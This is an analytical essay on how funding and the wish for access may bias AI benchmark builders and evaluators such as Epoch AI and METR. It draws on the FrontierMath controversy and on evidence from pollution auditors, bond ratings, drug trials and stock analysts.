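The FrontierMath benchmark was expensive to build. Mathematicians received roughly $300 to $1,000 for contributing problems, according to *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*. The technology investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, and Epoch approached several other possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI.

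Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out its terms with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has the problems and their solutions, except for a "holdout" set of 50 whose solutions Epoch planned to keep to itself. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could therefore run most of the benchmark itself whenever it liked.

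Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only in time for 20 December, when OpenAI presented its o3 model. OpenAI said o3 had solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, while earlier models had solved at most 2 percent. On the same day, Epoch added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper, but did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

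Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for their work. One contributor later wrote that they had inferred there was an industry sponsor, with OpenAI an obvious guess, and had drafted an email withdrawing from the project but never sent it. Others might have withdrawn if they had known. The contract only partly explains why they were not told, since Epoch AI has acknowledged that it was free to tell contributors an AI company was sponsoring the work and should have done so more systematically.

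The arrangement became a public controversy in January 2025, after a contractor complained about it online. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised. In *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, Meyer (2025) quotes Besiroglu as saying that OpenAI had agreed, but only verbally, not to train its models on the problems.

Even a company that kept such a promise could benefit from having the problems. It could test many versions of a model on them and keep whatever changes raised the score. It could also use the written solutions to check software that grades a model's reasoning. Nat McAleese of OpenAI denied that the company had done anything like this with o3, and said it had downloaded the problems long after it had finalised the training data. The denial is plausible, since OpenAI also needs tests that its models have not been prepared for, but outsiders could not verify it.

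### The 25 percent score

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, told Meyer's colleague that OpenAI had designed its presentation of o3 to make the company look closer to human-level AI than it was. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought o3's score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had never seen. Montti quotes Glazer in Search Engine Journal as promising that this test would be "airtight".

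The holdout set could not have been a complete safeguard on the terms Epoch had agreed, as the economist Paul Romer argues in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. OpenAI would receive the wording of the holdout problems and could pay other mathematicians to solve them. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

Epoch tested o3 after its release and published the results on 18 April 2025, finding that the model solved only about 10 percent of the problems, as Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3*. The difference has several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used a better scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) or let the model do more computing before it answered. The two organisations may also have used different problems, because the benchmark had grown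 from 180 to 290 problems. OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score that matched Epoch's, according to BusinessGhana, although the higher one got the attention.

The model had changed too. According to Candid.Technology, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI's technical staff said the company had made the released version cheaper and more useful in general. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* supports this explanation, reporting that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate reasoning test, also found the released model much weaker than the December one. If the high score had come from OpenAI having a copy of FrontierMath, only the FrontierMath score should have dropped.

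Epoch's test could not settle the matter, though, because it covered a different version of the model and OpenAI already had the solutions to most of the problems.

A later result is more informative. It comes from Tier 4, an extra set of still harder problems that OpenAI also paid for. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems with their solutions, and that Epoch keeps both the wording and the solutions of the other 20. This answers Romer's objection. In two attempts at the set, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five of the 20 that OpenAI had never received. The model did better on these unseen problems (25 percent) than on the ones OpenAI had (11 percent). The result gives no sign that OpenAI was using its copy to raise its scores, though with so few problems a small advantage from access could have gone unnoticed,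 and the result concerns a later model than o3.

The evidence shows that OpenAI and Epoch concealed who had paid for the benchmark and who held the answers, but not that anyone falsified a result. OpenAI measured the 25 percent score itself, so its money did not change a finding of Epoch's in this case. The money bought exclusive use of a test that the public believed to be independent, which made OpenAI's claim about its own product more convincing than it should have been. Disclosure in November would have prevented most of this harm.

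The benchmark has not obviously favoured OpenAI since then. In June 2026 Epoch released a second version after an audit found errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose for all models and that the models ranked in much the same order. Claude Fable 5, from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, ranked first. OpenAI appears to have paid for the audit, since Epoch lists the company as its client for a FrontierMath data audit that year. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* now discloses OpenAI's funding and its exclusive access to part of the benchmark.

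### How Epoch AI sells its work now

After the controversy, Epoch promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and access to data before they take part, and to publish both. It still works for AI companies, and for others with an interest in how AI develops. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists its clients, including these:

| Client | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25); the data audit and a verifier for a newer benchmark (2026) |
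| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); a test of its "AI co-mathematician" on FrontierMath (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Bridgewater's AIA Labs and Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Consultations and research for investors (2025–26) |
| EU AI Office and the UK's technology department | Consultations (2024–26) |
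| METR | Help with a software engineering benchmark (2025) |

Epoch gets most of its money from philanthropic grants and donations, so it could probably survive the loss of any one client. But it publishes the size of its large donations and not what clients pay it. Readers can see that OpenAI has paid Epoch several times, but not whether it paid thousands of dollars or millions. Its list of paid work may also omit jobs worth less than $30,000.

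Before taking on a client, Epoch asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable and whether the work will become public. It prefers public work but does not require it. Editorial independence is less useful to readers when a report stays private, because the client could use a favourable passage and withhold the rest. Epoch also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidising its clients.

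In July 2025 xAI paid Epoch AI to run Grok 4 on FrontierMath and supplied free computing credits. Epoch signed no non-disclosure agreement and committed to publishing all results. It reported that Grok 4 solved 2 percent of the Tier 4 problems, that technical errors had affected 8 of the 48 attempts, and that it had followed xAI's advice on one setting. This is only one case, but it shows that a paid evaluation can be published without depending on the client's approval. The FrontierMath contract did not give Epoch the same freedom to name OpenAI.

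Epoch has also changed how it sells a benchmark. A grant from Schmidt Sciences supported *Open Problems*, a set of unsolved questions from research mathematics. Epoch put the questions online and charges for the programs that check proposed solutions. On the project's *FrontierMath* page, Epoch promises to grant access on uniform terms and never exclusively, so no company can buy the private advantage that OpenAI got in 2024.

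The investors on the list create a different conflict. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers clients AI market forecasts and, for a retainer, answers within 24 hours. Investors want accurate forecasts before other investors get them, so they may have little reason to ask for flattering forecasts but good reason to want them kept private. Epoch also invests part of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It says gains from these stocks would give it more money when its work matters most. That is reasonable as insurance, but it means that an organisation known for measuring AI progress profits when investors expect more progress.

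### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The strongest evidence that payment can change findings comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire an outside auditor every year. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and often paid them less than the required measurements would have cost, so some auditors were presumably inventing the measurements.

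For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's regulator to test a different auditing system. They studied all 473 plants that had to hire a private auditor in two industrial regions, and randomly assigned about half of them to the new system (233, according to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development projects). The system had four parts, each with a rough equivalent in AI.

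| Part | How it worked in Gujarat | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Each plant had to use an auditor drawn at random | The European Commission's choice of outside experts |
| Payment | A central pool paid a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements | The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose |
| Rechecks | A technical agency repeated a random 20 percent of readings on unannounced visits | Repeat tests of public models |
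| Accuracy pay | From the second year, auditors earned more if the rechecks confirmed their readings | Scoring of dated forecasts |

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading below the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Auditors at plants in the new system were 80 percent less likely to make such a report. In response, these plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the dirtiest cutting the most.

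Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. Duflo and colleagues compared each auditor's reports from the two groups of plants and found that the same people reported more truthfully under the new system, so the improvement cannot have come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This weakens any defence of an evaluator that relies on the good character of its staff.

The experiment cannot show which of the four parts caused the improvement, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Duflo and colleagues have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy brought a further improvement in the second year, but it does not come from the random assignment. They also point out that an auditor could have taken the larger fee and kept inventing readings. In a study they cite of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, higher wages reduced corruption only when the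 chance of an audit was reasonably high. Central payment probably removed the auditors' reason to please the plant, and rechecks probably gave them a reason to do the work properly, but this is a guess. A fund that only chose and paid AI assessors would copy half of what Duflo and colleagues tested, so it could not count on the same result.

Some AI evaluations can be rechecked. When Epoch tested o3, it in effect rechecked OpenAI's measurement, although the model had changed in the meantime. METR's judgement that a company's catastrophic risk is low is much harder to recheck, because there is no measurement to repeat. Forecasts are easy to check, but only after a delay, and someone paid a fee to forecast for 2035 will receive it long before anyone can score the answer. Paying for accuracy would be practical for shorter forecasts. It would also fit the purpose of Apollo's ban on pay that depends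 on the findings, as long as the bonus rewarded correct answers whether or not they pleased the company.

The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't apply to AI evaluation. The regulators, auditors and plants there all agreed before the experiment that the old audits were unreliable, while nobody has produced evidence that AI evaluators invent results. Duflo and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. But plants in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors, as AI companies do when they hire Apollo, and limits on repeat contracts and the threat of losing certification did not make those audits reliable.

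### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Rating agencies are a closer match for AI forecasters because they judge the future. A bond rating expresses how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for ratings. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For about four years, the two leading agencies rated the same bonds while issuers paid Moody's and investors paid S&P.

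*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this gap to study corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. While investors paid S&P, it rated the same bonds lower than Moody's did. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose to match Moody's. Because the study compared S&P's ratings with Moody's, a general change in bond quality or the economy cannot explain the rise.

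S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average. This lowered issuers' interest rates by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, worth $51,000 a year in 1974. The ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating, as one would expect if the fees were influencing the analysts.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) disputes that reading, finding that after the agencies began to charge issuers, their ratings came to predict defaults better and earlier than those of agencies paid by investors. On this view, the higher ratings were more informative and not simply too generous. Both findings could be true, since an agency might predict better overall while still favouring its best customers. A company may also tell more to an agency it pays, and the same may be true for AI evaluators when a commercial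 relationship brings them better access.

Charging clients other than AI companies does not necessarily remove bias. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) summarises preliminary evidence that ratings paid for by investors can lean towards what those investors want, although scrutiny from sophisticated investors reduces the effect. Epoch's investor clients could create similar pressure if they already held large stakes in AI companies and wanted good news about them.

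The bond study suggests that the danger grows with the money at stake. A fixed fee for one test, such as Apollo might charge, should therefore worry readers less than a partnership on the scale of Anthropic's with Accenture. The bond study also suggests that evaluators should separate the people who find clients from those who make judgements. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one rating agency in which an internal surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the more business-minded team that issued the ratings.

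A bias of a fifth of a category would not show in any single rating. Jiang and colleagues could detect it only because two agencies had rated the same bonds on the same scale. AI does not yet have quite this kind of comparison. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 come close, because they cover both METR, which takes no cash from AI companies, and Apollo, which generally charges. But the two have different tasks, so their conclusions might differ for reasons unrelated to money. If OpenAI let both answer the same question about the same model, without seeing each other's work, readers could begin to compare them. Detecting an effect as small as the one at S&P would require many such pairs of answers.

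### Sponsored drug trials

Medicine has by far the most data. Since the mid-1990s, researchers have published hundreds of studies comparing industry-funded trials with other trials. Lundh and colleagues (2017) combined the best of them in a review for Cochrane, a network that assesses medical evidence. The review covered 75 studies comparing more than 8,000 trials of drugs and medical devices in total. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that earlier reviews had the same or similar results.

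The 2012 version of the review combined 48 studies and found that industry-funded studies were 32 percent more likely to report a positive outcome (95 percent confidence interval 21 to 44 percent). *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* gives this figure and adds that the industry-funded trials did no worse on other measures of quality, such as the risk of bias. One possible explanation was that their conclusions went further than their data justified. However, only five of 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery found an association with positive results.

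These comparisons do not prove that the money caused the difference. Sponsors were not assigned to trials at random, and a company may pay for trials of the drugs it expects to succeed. The Gujarat experiment and the bond study, which compared ratings of the same bond, give much better evidence of cause. The medical evidence is more useful for showing how a sponsor can get favourable results from honest measurements.

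One way is to choose a convenient comparison. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, which found that most industry-funded trials compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs or a different dose of the same drug. Such a trial can be accurate but doesn't show whether a competitor's drug works better. The comparison that made o3 famous had a similar weakness. OpenAI had measured o3's score in its own way, perhaps with much more computing, while the older models' scores of 2 percent or less came from Epoch. All the scores could be correct without showing how much better o3 was under the same conditions.

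Sponsors can also choose which questions researchers study. The same article describes a study of research projects sponsored by the food industry, which found that 40 percent looked at lack of physical activity as a cause of ill health and 10 percent at highly processed food. Such a collection can mislead even if every project in it is correct. Letting sponsors choose the questions is probably the most serious risk for a forecasting organisation with paying clients, and METR refuses company money partly to prevent this. Epoch reduces the risk by choosing projects partly on its own view of what matters.

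Readers can detect some of this if an evaluator commits to a method before it knows the result. In medicine, researchers have found discrepancies between the plans for sponsored trials and the published reports, which they could discover only because the plans existed. Before any model had solved a problem in *Open Problems*, Epoch similarly published a list of reasons it might later give for discounting a success, for example that a company had spent a month of supercomputer time on a search that needed little mathematical insight. If a paying company does solve a problem that way, Epoch will find it harder to leave out that reservation.

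## Whether the wish to keep access changes findings

Access can influence an evaluator in much the same way as money. METR takes no fees that an AI company could withhold as punishment, but a company can decline to invite it back. An evaluator that studies unreleased models would then lose much of what it studies, and its donors might question whether to keep funding it.

A company that resents a report can, without making any threat, answer the evaluator's next request slowly, offer a narrower task or send a less knowledgeable employee to an interview. It might also do these things because its engineers are busy, and the evaluator cannot easily tell the difference. An evaluator who wants to keep access has a reason to be agreeable in many small decisions, such as which deletions to argue about and which of two accurate words to use. These decisions may make the rest of the report milder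 without changing its main conclusion.

The wish for access can also affect what the public reads without changing any evaluator's opinion. Suppose some evaluators are blunt and others tactful, and companies mostly invite the tactful ones back. After a few years, tactful evaluators will have written most of the reports based on inside access. Each may be sincere, so checking individual evaluators' honesty would not reveal the problem.

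### METR's account of its own report

The most direct evidence from AI comes from METR, which described how its relations with companies had affected its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report came from a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which of their non-public information it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. METR considered this a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, but acknowledged that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

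One reason is that a company could withdraw without the public finding out. It could do this at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, apparently even after reading METR's private report and disliking it. METR does not suggest that any company did so, but readers cannot check whether any companies started the process besides the four that finished it.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note. METR rarely contested redactions. It set a "relatively high bar" for doing so because, it said, its work depends on strong working relationships with companies. It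 gave the same reason for offering the silent exit.

METR sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful writer does this, but an evaluator may apply the rule more strictly to criticism than to praise, and METR does not say whether it also left out weakly supported praise. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' capabilities or safety, which was probably a greater loss to readers. A ranking could have given the lowest-ranked company a reason to improve, and forecasters would have liked to know which company was ahead.

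METR still stands by its claims and conclusions. Its position is plausible, because most of the concessions it describes affected details, tone and comparisons, and an organisation trying to hide a serious distortion would be unlikely to disclose so much. But METR was assessing its own judgement, and readers could not see the removed material. Its account shows that the wish to keep good relations changed the report, but not whether it changed the conclusions.

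A commenter on METR's post wrote that "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". This was probably true in early 2026 but became less true in September, when several chief executives publicly called for embedded evaluators. A company that has made such a promise needs somebody credible to let in, and few organisations qualify. METR has since obtained somewhat better terms, although Anthropic still redacted most of its best evidence in November.

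### Criticism and continued access

In May 2026, METR reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected to Anthropic's staff survey and argued that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely. If companies punished criticism, METR should have had trouble with Anthropic after this review.

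Five months later, Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. In its announcement, Anthropic mentioned METR's reviews of its risk reports as part of their work together. The criticism had evidently not ended the relationship. It may have made METR more useful to the company, because praise from an evaluator that never objects is not very credible. In November METR partly disagreed with Anthropic again, this time from inside the company.

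This is evidence against the simplest version of the worry, that an evaluator will lose its access after one critical report. However, METR agreed with Anthropic on both occasions that the risk of catastrophe was low. A company would have much more reason to exclude an evaluator that told it to withdraw its main product or stop training the next one. Anthropic had also publicly promised to give evaluators access, so excluding the best-known one would have been embarrassing. The case is weaker evidence of how a company that has made no such promise would behave, or of what Anthropic would do if keeping the promise hurt its business.

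An evaluator that could work without a company's help would have less to fear from losing access. METR labels its model evaluations by whether the developer took part. Of 15 reports on one of its pages, 12 are labelled "Partnership" and three "No company involvement". The three cover models from DeepSeek and Qwen in China, while all the reports on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were partnerships. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped cooperating, METR could still test their public models without their consent, as it does with the Chinese ones, but it would lose access to their unreleased models.

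The labels are useful to readers, but they can't show whether partnership makes METR more lenient, because the models in the two groups differ in too many other ways. A better test would be for two METR teams to assess the same public model separately, one that deals with the developer and one that does not.

### What METR's staff may say and predict

Evaluators with access to a company also have to keep its secrets. Under METR's confidentiality policy, staff may comment on AI companies only on the basis of public information. They may point out that a company's published safety framework lacks something METR recommends, or that one company's model did better than another's in METR's tests. They should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company has anything close to being able to do a certain task. METR makes an exception for its official communications.

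The rule is easy to understand, because someone who has seen several unreleased models reveals something about them by saying that no company can do a task yet. But forecasters would find that statement very valuable, because they would learn whether the public record is up to date.

METR's list of easy ways to slip up includes betting on public prediction markets about subjects on which staff may have inside knowledge. In these markets, people trade contracts that pay out if a certain event happens, and the price serves as a forecast, so a trade can reveal a secret. Suppose an employee has privately seen a model pass a difficult test and buys contracts that pay out if any model passes it by June. The purchase raises the price, which makes the forecast more accurate but also leaks the company's result.

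The policy forbids hints of good news as well as bad, so it does not push METR's staff towards flattering a company. But it makes it harder for them to forecast publicly on the questions they know most about. If private data contradict a forecast that an employee has already published, leaving it unchanged misleads readers, while changing or withdrawing it may reveal what the employee has seen. METR warns staff that confirming they lack access to something can also reveal information, by exclusion.

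These limits also keep staff from freely building a public record of predictions on the subjects they study at a company. A forecaster who wants to comment often and publicly may therefore prefer not to have confidential access, even on generous terms.

### Stock analysts before 2000

Researchers have studied the effect of wanting to keep access most thoroughly among stock analysts, who forecast companies' earnings. Until October 2000, American companies could give some analysts private hints about their next results, so analysts had good reason to stay on friendly terms with managers.

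Lim (2001), in *Rationality and Analysts' Forecast Bias*, argued that an analyst who cared only about accuracy might still choose to be too optimistic. The argument rests on a standard piece of arithmetic:

expected squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the average amount by which forecasts are too high or too low, and variance measures how widely the errors scatter around that average. In an invented example, an analyst with no bias and little help from managers makes errors with a standard deviation of 10 cents a share, so the expected squared error is 0² + 10², or 100. A second analyst pleases the managers by shading every forecast up by 3 cents, and the hints they give in return reduce the standard deviation to 8 cents. The second analyst's expected squared error is 3² + 8², or 73, so these forecasts are more accurate despite their bias.

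Lim found that individual analysts' forecasts fitted this model, and that their bias varied predictably with the characteristics of the analyst and the company. If the argument is right, a good record of accuracy does not show that a forecaster is free of bias. Readers who compared forecasters only by their errors might even prefer the one who had traded favours for information. They could correct for a steady bias of 3 cents, but only if they had enough past forecasts to estimate it, which nobody has for AI evaluators.

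Mest and Plummer (2003), in *Analysts' Rationality and Forecast Bias*, added that the bias should depend on how much managers care about the number being forecast, so they compared forecasts of earnings with forecasts of sales. If the same applies to AI evaluators, bias is most likely in findings that matter greatly to the company, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold that would delay its release.

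Managers like a high earnings forecast early in the year, which supports the share price, and a low one just before the results, which the company can then beat. Managers who plan to sell their own shares after the announcement benefit most. Ke and Yu (2006), in *The Effect of Issuing Biased Earnings Forecasts on Analysts' Access to Management*, tested whether analysts who followed this pattern got anything in return. They used forecasts from January 1983 to June 2000, and their annual sample covered 7,871 analysts.

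Ke and Yu ranked the analysts who followed each company by the accuracy of their last forecast, from 0 for the worst to 100 for the best. Analysts whose forecasts started too high and ended at or below the actual result ranked about 6.5 points higher than the others, after adjustments for factors such as experience and the date of the forecast. The difference between the analysts with the most and the least experience of a company was only about 1.3 points. The advantage grew to about 7.6 points where managers were selling many shares and earnings were hard to predict. Analysts who were too optimistic from start to finish did worse, so managers apparently rewarded that pattern rather than optimism in general.

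Analysts who used the pattern more were also less likely to lose their jobs. About 15 percent of analysts lost their jobs in an average year, but the risk was about one percentage point lower for those who used the pattern one standard deviation more than average, after accounting for how accurate they already were. Ke and Yu could not see why people left, so they counted everyone who disappeared from the database or moved from a large brokerage to a small one as having lost their job. Some of these people may have left for something better.

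A larger weakness of the study is that nobody observed the private conversations, so Ke and Yu inferred access from accuracy. A skilled analyst might produce the same pattern for other reasons, although the result held when Ke and Yu controlled for the accuracy of each analyst's first forecast. Analysts also had other motives for optimism. Hong and Kubik note that brokers want optimistic forecasts to attract buyers and earn commissions, and they mention explanations based on psychology and on which analysts choose to cover a company. Investment banking fees were another possible motive, but Ke and Yu found the same pattern at brokerages with no investment banking business, so these fees cannot be the whole explanation.

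Managers seem to have been selective about whom they helped. The analysts who used the pattern tended to be more experienced, to work for larger brokerages and to rank as "All-Stars" in a magazine's annual survey of investors. Ke and Yu suggest that managers prefer to cooperate with analysts who can influence the market. Although a strong reputation may make AI evaluators more careful, it also gives AI companies a similar reason to court them, because a respected evaluator's good opinion has more influence.

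The direction of any bias in AI forecasts is harder to guess. A company that is raising money may welcome a forecast of rapid progress but also want regulators to hear that its models are not yet dangerous. A forecaster hoping for access could please it by exaggerating capabilities and playing down risks, so a forecast that favours an AI company is not necessarily more cautious about progress.

### After the ban on selective disclosure

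The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, banned selective disclosure in a rule called Regulation Fair Disclosure. From 23 October 2000, a company that deliberately gave important private information to analysts or investors had to publish it at the same time. If it disclosed such information by accident, it had to publish it promptly.

The SEC's *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000) gives fairness to ordinary investors as one reason for its rule against selective disclosure. It also gives a reason that applies closely to AI evaluators. Managers could use information to win favour with analysts, who might feel pressure to slant their work to keep receiving it. The SEC cited reports that companies sometimes excluded critical analysts from calls and meetings. It received nearly 6,000 comment letters, mostly from individual investors who supported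 the rule. Some critics predicted that companies would react by telling everyone less.

The ban helps test Ke and Yu's explanation. If analysts were favourable to companies in return for information, being favourable should have stopped improving their accuracy once companies could no longer supply the information privately. Ke and Yu cite Chen and Matsumoto (2006), who found that before the ban, analysts who upgraded a company's shares became more accurate than those who downgraded them, but that this advantage disappeared afterwards. This is better evidence than a simple link between bias and accuracy, because differences in skill would not have disappeared when the rule changed.

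The effect on overall accuracy is less clear. Agrawal, Chadha and Chen (2006), in *Who Is Afraid of Reg FD?*, examined almost ten years of quarterly forecasts and found that they became less accurate after the ban, especially early forecasts and those for smaller companies. Analysts also disagreed with each other more. Findlay and Mathew (2006), in *An Examination of the Differential Impact of Regulation FD*, also found that accuracy fell overall.

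Other researchers found little or no harm. Partha Mohanram and Shyam Sunder studied forecasts from October 1999 to December 2001 and found that accuracy did not worsen, according to Kellogg Insight's *Savvy Financial Analysts Adapt to Regulation 'Fair Disclosure'* (2007). An early comparison from New York University's Stern School of Business showed a wider spread of forecasts but little change in the median analyst's error.

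Comparing forecasts from before and after the ban can easily mislead. The ban came as the technology boom was collapsing, which would have made earnings harder to predict under any rule, and further regulation of analysts followed soon afterwards. *Did Analyst Forecast Accuracy and Dispersion Improve after 2002* (Espahbodi, Espahbodi and Espahbodi, 2015) found that accuracy improved for a while after the new rules of the early 2000s but had declined significantly by 2013, though much else could have affected it over such a long period.

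The studies agree more closely about which analysts lost their advantage. Findlay and Mathew found that working for a large brokerage and having long experience of a company no longer predicted which analysts would be more accurate. Mohanram and Sunder also found that large brokerages lost their lead, although their All-Star analysts continued to do well. Some of the advantage that had looked like expertise before the ban evidently came from privileged access.

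Analysts responded by finding out more for themselves. Mohanram and Sunder estimated that the information that companies gave to everyone was about as good as before, while the information analysts gathered independently got better. In Sunder's example, a favoured analyst whom a retailer no longer tells about its sales can visit its shops, count the customers and estimate what they spend. Analysts at large brokerages covered about one company fewer on average, presumably because this kind of work takes longer. Sunder thinks investors benefited, because analysts who depend on a company for information "can become a marketing tool for the company".

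A similar rule for AI would require a company to publish whatever it told a forecaster. OpenAI did roughly this by choice when it released its loss data to everyone at once. The rule would suit facts such as dates, headcounts and benchmark scores, but not a list of weaknesses in a company's security, which nobody should publish. The SEC's rule makes an exception for people who owe the company a duty of confidence. An evaluator bound to secrecy would be more like those people than like the favoured analysts, so lawmakers could not expect a copy of the rule to remove the pressure on evaluators.

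AI evaluators should be harder to sway than analysts in some ways, because they do not sell shares or depend on brokerage clients, and METR discloses a good deal about its terms. But an analyst who lost a manager's favour could still read the company's audited accounts. An AI evaluator who loses access has no equivalent, because no law makes AI companies publish such detailed figures about their unreleased models. The evidence from analysts makes it likely that the wish for access has some effect on evaluators, but its size could be quite different.

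### When a biased insider is still useful

Even if access makes evaluators gentler, they may know so much more than outsiders that readers should still prefer their reports. An example with invented numbers shows this trade-off.

Suppose that 30 percent of AI models have a certain serious problem. An insider with good access detects the problem in 90 percent of the models that have it and wrongly flags 10 percent of those that do not. For an outsider, the figures are 70 percent and 30 percent. The outsider publishes everything, but the insider wants to be invited back and so replaces one adverse finding in three with a clean report.

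The insider gives a model with the problem a clean report 40 percent of the time, missing the problem in 10 percent of cases and suppressing it in another 30 percent (a third of the 90 percent in which the insider detects it). A model without the problem gets a clean report 93.3 percent of the time, because the insider correctly finds nothing in 90 percent of cases and suppresses a false alarm in another 3.3 percent.

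The strength of a clean report as evidence depends on the ratio of these two figures, called the likelihood ratio. It is 3/7 for both the insider (40 divided by 93.3) and the outsider (30 divided by 70). A reader multiplies this ratio by the odds they gave the problem before reading the report. If they thought the chance was 30 percent, or odds of 3 to 7, the new odds are 9 to 49. That is a chance of 9 in 58, or about 16 percent.

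| | Outsider | Insider who publishes everything | Insider who suppresses one adverse finding in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean report when the problem exists | 30% | 10% | 40% |
| Clean report when it does not | 70% | 90% | 93.3% |
| Likelihood ratio of a clean report | 3/7 | 1/9 | 3/7 |
| Chance of the problem after a clean report | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Chance of the problem after an adverse report | 50% | 79% | 79% |

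With these numbers, suppression makes a clean report from the insider no more reassuring than one from the outsider. If the insider suppressed half of all adverse findings, its clean report would leave a 20 percent chance of the problem and would be less reassuring than the outsider's. But the insider's adverse reports are still much stronger evidence, raising the chance of the problem to 79 percent, compared with 50 percent for the outsider's, because the insider raises fewer false alarms and has nothing to gain from inventing bad news. A reader should therefore take criticism from an evaluator with access very seriously and be more careful with its reassurance.

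The outsider also brings more of the real problems to public attention, 70 percent against the insider's 60. But the outsider publishes false alarms about 30 percent of sound models, compared with under 7 percent for the insider. A government able to investigate every warning might prefer the outsider's reports, while one that could follow up only a few would get more from the insider's.

The calculation assumes that the insider is as likely to suppress a correct finding as a false alarm. METR says the unflattering claims it left out were not solidly defensible. If evaluators mainly drop their weakest findings, many of the dropped findings will be mistaken, and suppression will do less harm than in the example. It will do more harm if they drop the findings that would most embarrass a company, because some of those will be correct and important.

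The reader also has to know how often the insider suppresses findings. Someone who wrongly believed that the insider published everything would read a clean report and put the chance of a problem at 5 percent, when it was 16. Disclosure can correct much of this error. Suppose the insider still withheld a third of adverse findings but announced each missing report. The clean reports would then be as reassuring as those of an insider who published everything. In this simplified case the announcement would be as alarming as an adverse report, since the insider withholds nothing else. Real companies may leave an assessment for harmless reasons, so readers would learn less from an announced exit than from an adverse report, but still more than from a silent exit.

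## Donors who hold stakes in AI companies

METR and the AI Futures Project, like most other nonprofits in the field, rely mainly on donors. Some of the largest of these donors have invested in the AI companies that the nonprofits study. A nonprofit that refuses corporate funding can still accept money from these donors.

### Investors who fund forecasters and evaluators

Anthropic raised $124 million in its first funding round, in May 2021. The company announced that Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, had led the round. The other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. All three also give money to AI safety work.

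Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of the $7 billion that Coefficient Giving has given away, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025) reports that the couple have moved a $500 million stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit vehicle that will reinvest the returns. They also gave $30 million to OpenAI's nonprofit arm in 2017, as a grant rather than an investment, and it came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Open Philanthropy's co-founder. Their fortune began with Facebook, now Meta, which also builds frontier models, so any Meta shares they still own are another stake in AI.

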